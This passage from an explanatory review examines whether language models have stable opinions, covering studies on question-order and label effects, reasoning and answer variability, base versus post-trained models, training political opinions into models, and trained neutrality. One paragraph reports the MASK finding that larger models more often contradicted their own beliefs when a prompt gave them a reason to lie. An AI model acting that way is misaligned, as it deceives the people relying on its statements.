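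However, a model can be certain of an answer without having a view. In polls of people, the order of two yes/no questions often changes the answers to each, but the share of people who answer the two differently stays about the same. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) tested whether this also holds for a post-trained Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters. The model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 on 17 of 18 question pairs, yet changing which label stood for "yes" altered several of the results. The labels therefore partly determined the model's answers, even though it was nearly certain under each set of labels.

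The models Huang tested were all recent frontier models, but they still differed greatly in how much the answer form affected them, so factors other than capability also matter.

### Why a frontier model was the most sensitive to context

Trhlik and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend when they changed the writing task. When models compared countries, the task significantly changed the choices of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, in 15 of 60 comparisons. It did so in 20 to 22 comparisons for the three models in the middle and in 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable. When models ranked 50 outcomes, the task had a significant effect in 12% of comparisons for Llama and 33% for Claude.

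Some of this difference comes from noise. Outcomes moved about the same distance between two contexts in both rankings, an average of 2.7 places for the small Llama and 2.6 for Claude, but more of Claude's changes were distinguishable from chance. Exchange rates between outcomes, however, changed more for Claude. For a typical pair, the highest rate across contexts was 3.68 times the lowest, compared with 1.69 times for the small Llama. Five models are too few to show whether capability or something else about Claude was responsible.

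Both trends can be real because they concern different kinds of variation. A capable model has learned that option order carries no information about the right answer, and that a video script and a school essay have different audiences. Learning both would make the model less sensitive to form and more sensitive to context.

In MASK, Ren and colleagues similarly found that larger models answered neutral questions more consistently but were more likely to contradict their beliefs when the prompt gave them a reason to lie. Across 27 models, honesty correlated with training compute at about −0.6. The scoring may explain part of this correlation, since a model without a consistent belief can't count as lying, and small models more often lacked one.

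Two other findings by Tosato and colleagues fit this division less neatly. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the larger models' answers steadier and the smaller models' answers much more variable, which suggests that larger models make better use of context. But the four largest models varied more when the researchers paraphrased the questions than when they only reordered them, while the smaller models showed no clear difference. The larger models may have been responding to real differences in meaning among the 100 paraphrases of each question. Or question order may affect them so little that even a modest effect of paraphrasing is large by comparison.

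### Reasoning before answering

In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model more consistent. They surveyed ten models on 20 subjects, including free speech, surrogacy and immigration. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or after reviewing their own reasoning, and they answered each question five times.

Kour and colleagues scored answers from −1 to 1 according to which side they favoured and how strongly. They defined the reliability of a model's answers to a question as

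$$r = 1 - \text{average over pairs of runs of } \frac{|p_i - p_j|}{2}$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the scores from two runs. If a model answers "agree" (0.5) four times and "strongly agree" (1) once, its reliability is 0.9.

The reliability of direct answers ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. Reasoning lowered reliability for nine of the ten models, and with self-review it ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. The drops were small, and the largest was from 0.92 to 0.82 for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model.

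Tosato and colleagues also found, with more recent models, that reasoning made answers vary more between runs for Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude models. More reasoning effort had the same effect on OpenAI's open models. Yet for most of the Qwen and OpenAI models, the final answer had a higher probability after reasoning than without it.

These two results are compatible. Suppose a model that answers directly puts 60% on "agree". If it reasons first, perhaps 60% of its lines of reasoning end in favour, and after those it puts 99% on "agree". After the other 40% it puts 1%. It still agrees about 60% of the time, but almost all the randomness is now in the reasoning rather than the final word. A researcher who looked only at the probability of the final answer would think the model had a firm view.

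Both studies measured variation between runs, and reasoning seems to affect biases caused by form differently. It greatly reduced DeepSeek V4 Flash's tendency to choose by letter in Won and colleagues' dilemmas, and the effects of word, position and label on Claude Opus 5 in Huang's. So a model that reasons may give less biased answers that vary somewhat more by chance. This is usually better for measuring opinions, because chance variation averages out when the question is repeated.

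Whether a model explains itself before answering is also part of the question format, and it can affect the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared direct choices about affordable housing with choices that followed a brief explanation. The explanation affected Gemma 3 12B's choices a great deal and Qwen 2.5 14B's much less.

### What base models do with a survey

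Comparisons between base models and their post-trained versions give conflicting results. Kandlinger and colleagues found that instruction training cut the variance of answers by about half. Moore and colleagues, testing earlier models, found that base models were mostly more consistent.

A base model can give consistent answers simply because it tends to pick whichever option comes first. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put opinion questions to three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Rewording the questions would hardly change such answers, but reversing the options would change nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues therefore did not treat the answers as preferences.

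The large base models in Moore and colleagues' study didn't have this habit, but the measure of consistency may have favoured them. It is a distance between probabilities, from 0 to 1, so a model with weak leanings on everything will look consistent even when it changes sides. If a base model's support for a policy falls from 55% to 45%, the distance is only 0.007, compared with 0.71 if a post-trained model's support falls from 95% to 5%.

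The same feature complicates Moore and colleagues' finding that models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people. They recorded each person's answer as a single choice, so any changed answer counted in full, while a model could shift its probabilities and lose little measured consistency.

Post-training also made consistency less even across topics. On the consistency scale for related questions, where 0 is perfect and 0.46 is a complete reversal, Llama 3 70B scored about 0 on women's rights and 0.4 on euthanasia. Its base version scored about 0.1 and 0.2. We would expect roughly this pattern on the no-opinion reading, with steady answers where training supplied them and unsteady ones elsewhere. But the people in the study were just as uneven, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they lacked opinions on women's rights.

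### Teaching a model opinions

Liu and colleagues studied this more directly by training opinions into the three base models. They chose survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite sides, and did the same for groups that differed in education and religion. They wrote 25 rewordings of half the questions and trained the models on answers from the two groups, mixed in 11 proportions. They used three training methods, alone or in sequence: imitating the answers, learning to prefer one answer to another, and reinforcement learning.

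The models exaggerated the majority in their training data. After training on answers that were 60% Democratic, Llama 3.1 8B matched the Democrats on 72% of the questions where it matched either group. The preference also appeared on questions outside the training data. Across all the party experiments with this model, its score was on average 36 points from an even split on the trained questions and 19 points on the new ones.

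Most of these apparent opinions reversed when the researchers listed the options in reverse order. If Democrats had chosen the first option of four, a model trained on their answers tended to choose the first option again, although it now expressed the Republican view. Replacing the option numbers with letters also weakened the preferences, especially in models trained with more than imitation. The preferences did survive when the researchers asked which statement was "closer to your own view", and when they told the model that there was no right answer.

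Much of what the models learned was evidently which option number to pick. The 25 rewordings changed the questions but not the options, so a model could do well in training just by picking the right number. This could also explain part of the spread to new questions. On religion, evangelical Protestants' answers had the higher option number in 67% of the trained questions, so a general lean towards high numbers could look like an evangelical outlook.

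Option numbers probably don't explain the whole effect. Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the trained models' answers to ordinary tasks, including mathematics problems with no options, and the smaller models acquired slight leanings in the same direction. When two smaller models learned from models with opposite leanings, they ended up between 1.5 and 5.6 points apart on the trained questions, on average, compared with 63 points for the models that produced their training answers.

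Ordinary post-training doesn't remove format sensitivity. When Liu and colleagues tested the developers' own post-trained versions of similar models, reversing the options changed the model's choice on about half the questions, more than any other alteration they tried. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, a small model showed similar order effects whether the researchers gave it a group's views through extra training or a persona prompt, so the effects probably came from the underlying model.

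Training can also make a model's answers more stable without giving it the intended trait. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained five models on essays by people with known personality profiles. The models' questionnaire answers then varied less when the researchers rephrased the prompts, but the essays contained too few cues for the models to acquire the writers' profiles.

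These experiments count against treating steadiness under rewording as sufficient evidence of an opinion. They don't show that larger models' opinions consist of option numbers, because those models learn from a huge variety of text rather than a few thousand survey answers in a fixed layout.

### Trained neutrality

A model can also answer consistently because its developer trained it not to take sides, in which case its answers don't favour any position.

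Kour and colleagues' measure of consistency within a subject shows how this can mislead. They averaged a model's answers to each question, calculated the standard deviation across questions on the same subject, and subtracted it from 1. A model that is always neutral scores a perfect 1. A model that mildly agrees with one side on half the questions and with the other side on the rest scores 0.5. A model that strongly supports one side on nine questions out of ten and strongly opposes it on the tenth scores only 0.4, although its position is clearer than the second model's.

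In Kour and colleagues' data, models that gave stronger answers scored much lower on consistency, with a correlation of about −0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave the strongest answers and had the lowest consistency within subjects, even though it was the most reliable when asked the same question again. Newer models gave stronger answers than their predecessors and were less consistent. Kour and colleagues find this worrying, but the older models may have scored better mainly because their answers were weaker.

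Self-review raised this kind of consistency for all ten models compared with reasoning alone. Eight of them also gave milder answers, which probably explains some of the gain. GPT-4 Turbo's answers, however, became both slightly stronger and more consistent.

Strength and consistency are more informative when considered together. Averaged over the models, answers on women's rights and environmentalism were strong and mostly on one side, which is evidence of a stable opinion about each subject. Answers on religion were steady but close to neutral, and answers on free speech were strong but fell on both sides, so neither set is evidence of a stable opinion.

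If a model that is neutral in surveys also presents both sides in its open-ended answers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly did in the Washington Post's test, it has no stable opinion on the issue in the sense used here. It may still have a stable opinion that a chatbot shouldn't take sides.

Neutrality is much less stable when it means being evenly divided. Liu and colleagues trained some models on equal numbers of Democratic and Republican answers, so these models gave a mixture of the two. When a prompt attributed the opposite answer to some source, models that were evenly divided after both stages of training switched on 21% of the questions where they had matched the group they leaned towards. Models that leaned clearly and consistently to one party switched on 2% or less.

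### Whether a trained opinion is still an opinion

Suppose a model favours rent control in surveys, essays and advice, but only because its developer trained it to. One could argue that this still counts as the model's opinion, since people also absorb many of their opinions from others. Everything a model tends to say comes from some stage of its training. If that disqualified an opinion, no model could have one, and experiments on format sensitivity would be pointless.

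Early training can also make a preference harder to change. Among Liu and colleagues' models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, those that already leaned that way after the first stage changed their answers on 2% of questions in the test with an attributed answer, compared with 9% for those that were evenly divided after the first stage.

The opposite answer is that an opinion must be connected to other things the model accepts. A press officer can defend a company's policy in any wording without believing in it. On this view, training a model to endorse rent control only teaches it to repeat a line, unless the model also draws on reasons for the policy, takes related positions and responds to evidence that the policy has failed.

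The difference raised in this objection is real, but it doesn't depend on who instilled the opinion. A person can repeat a slogan picked up by accident, and a developer could in principle train a model on arguments about housing until it reached its own conclusion. The models that followed option numbers lacked an opinion because their answers depended on the layout of the page, and this would be just as true if they had picked up the habit from ordinary web text.
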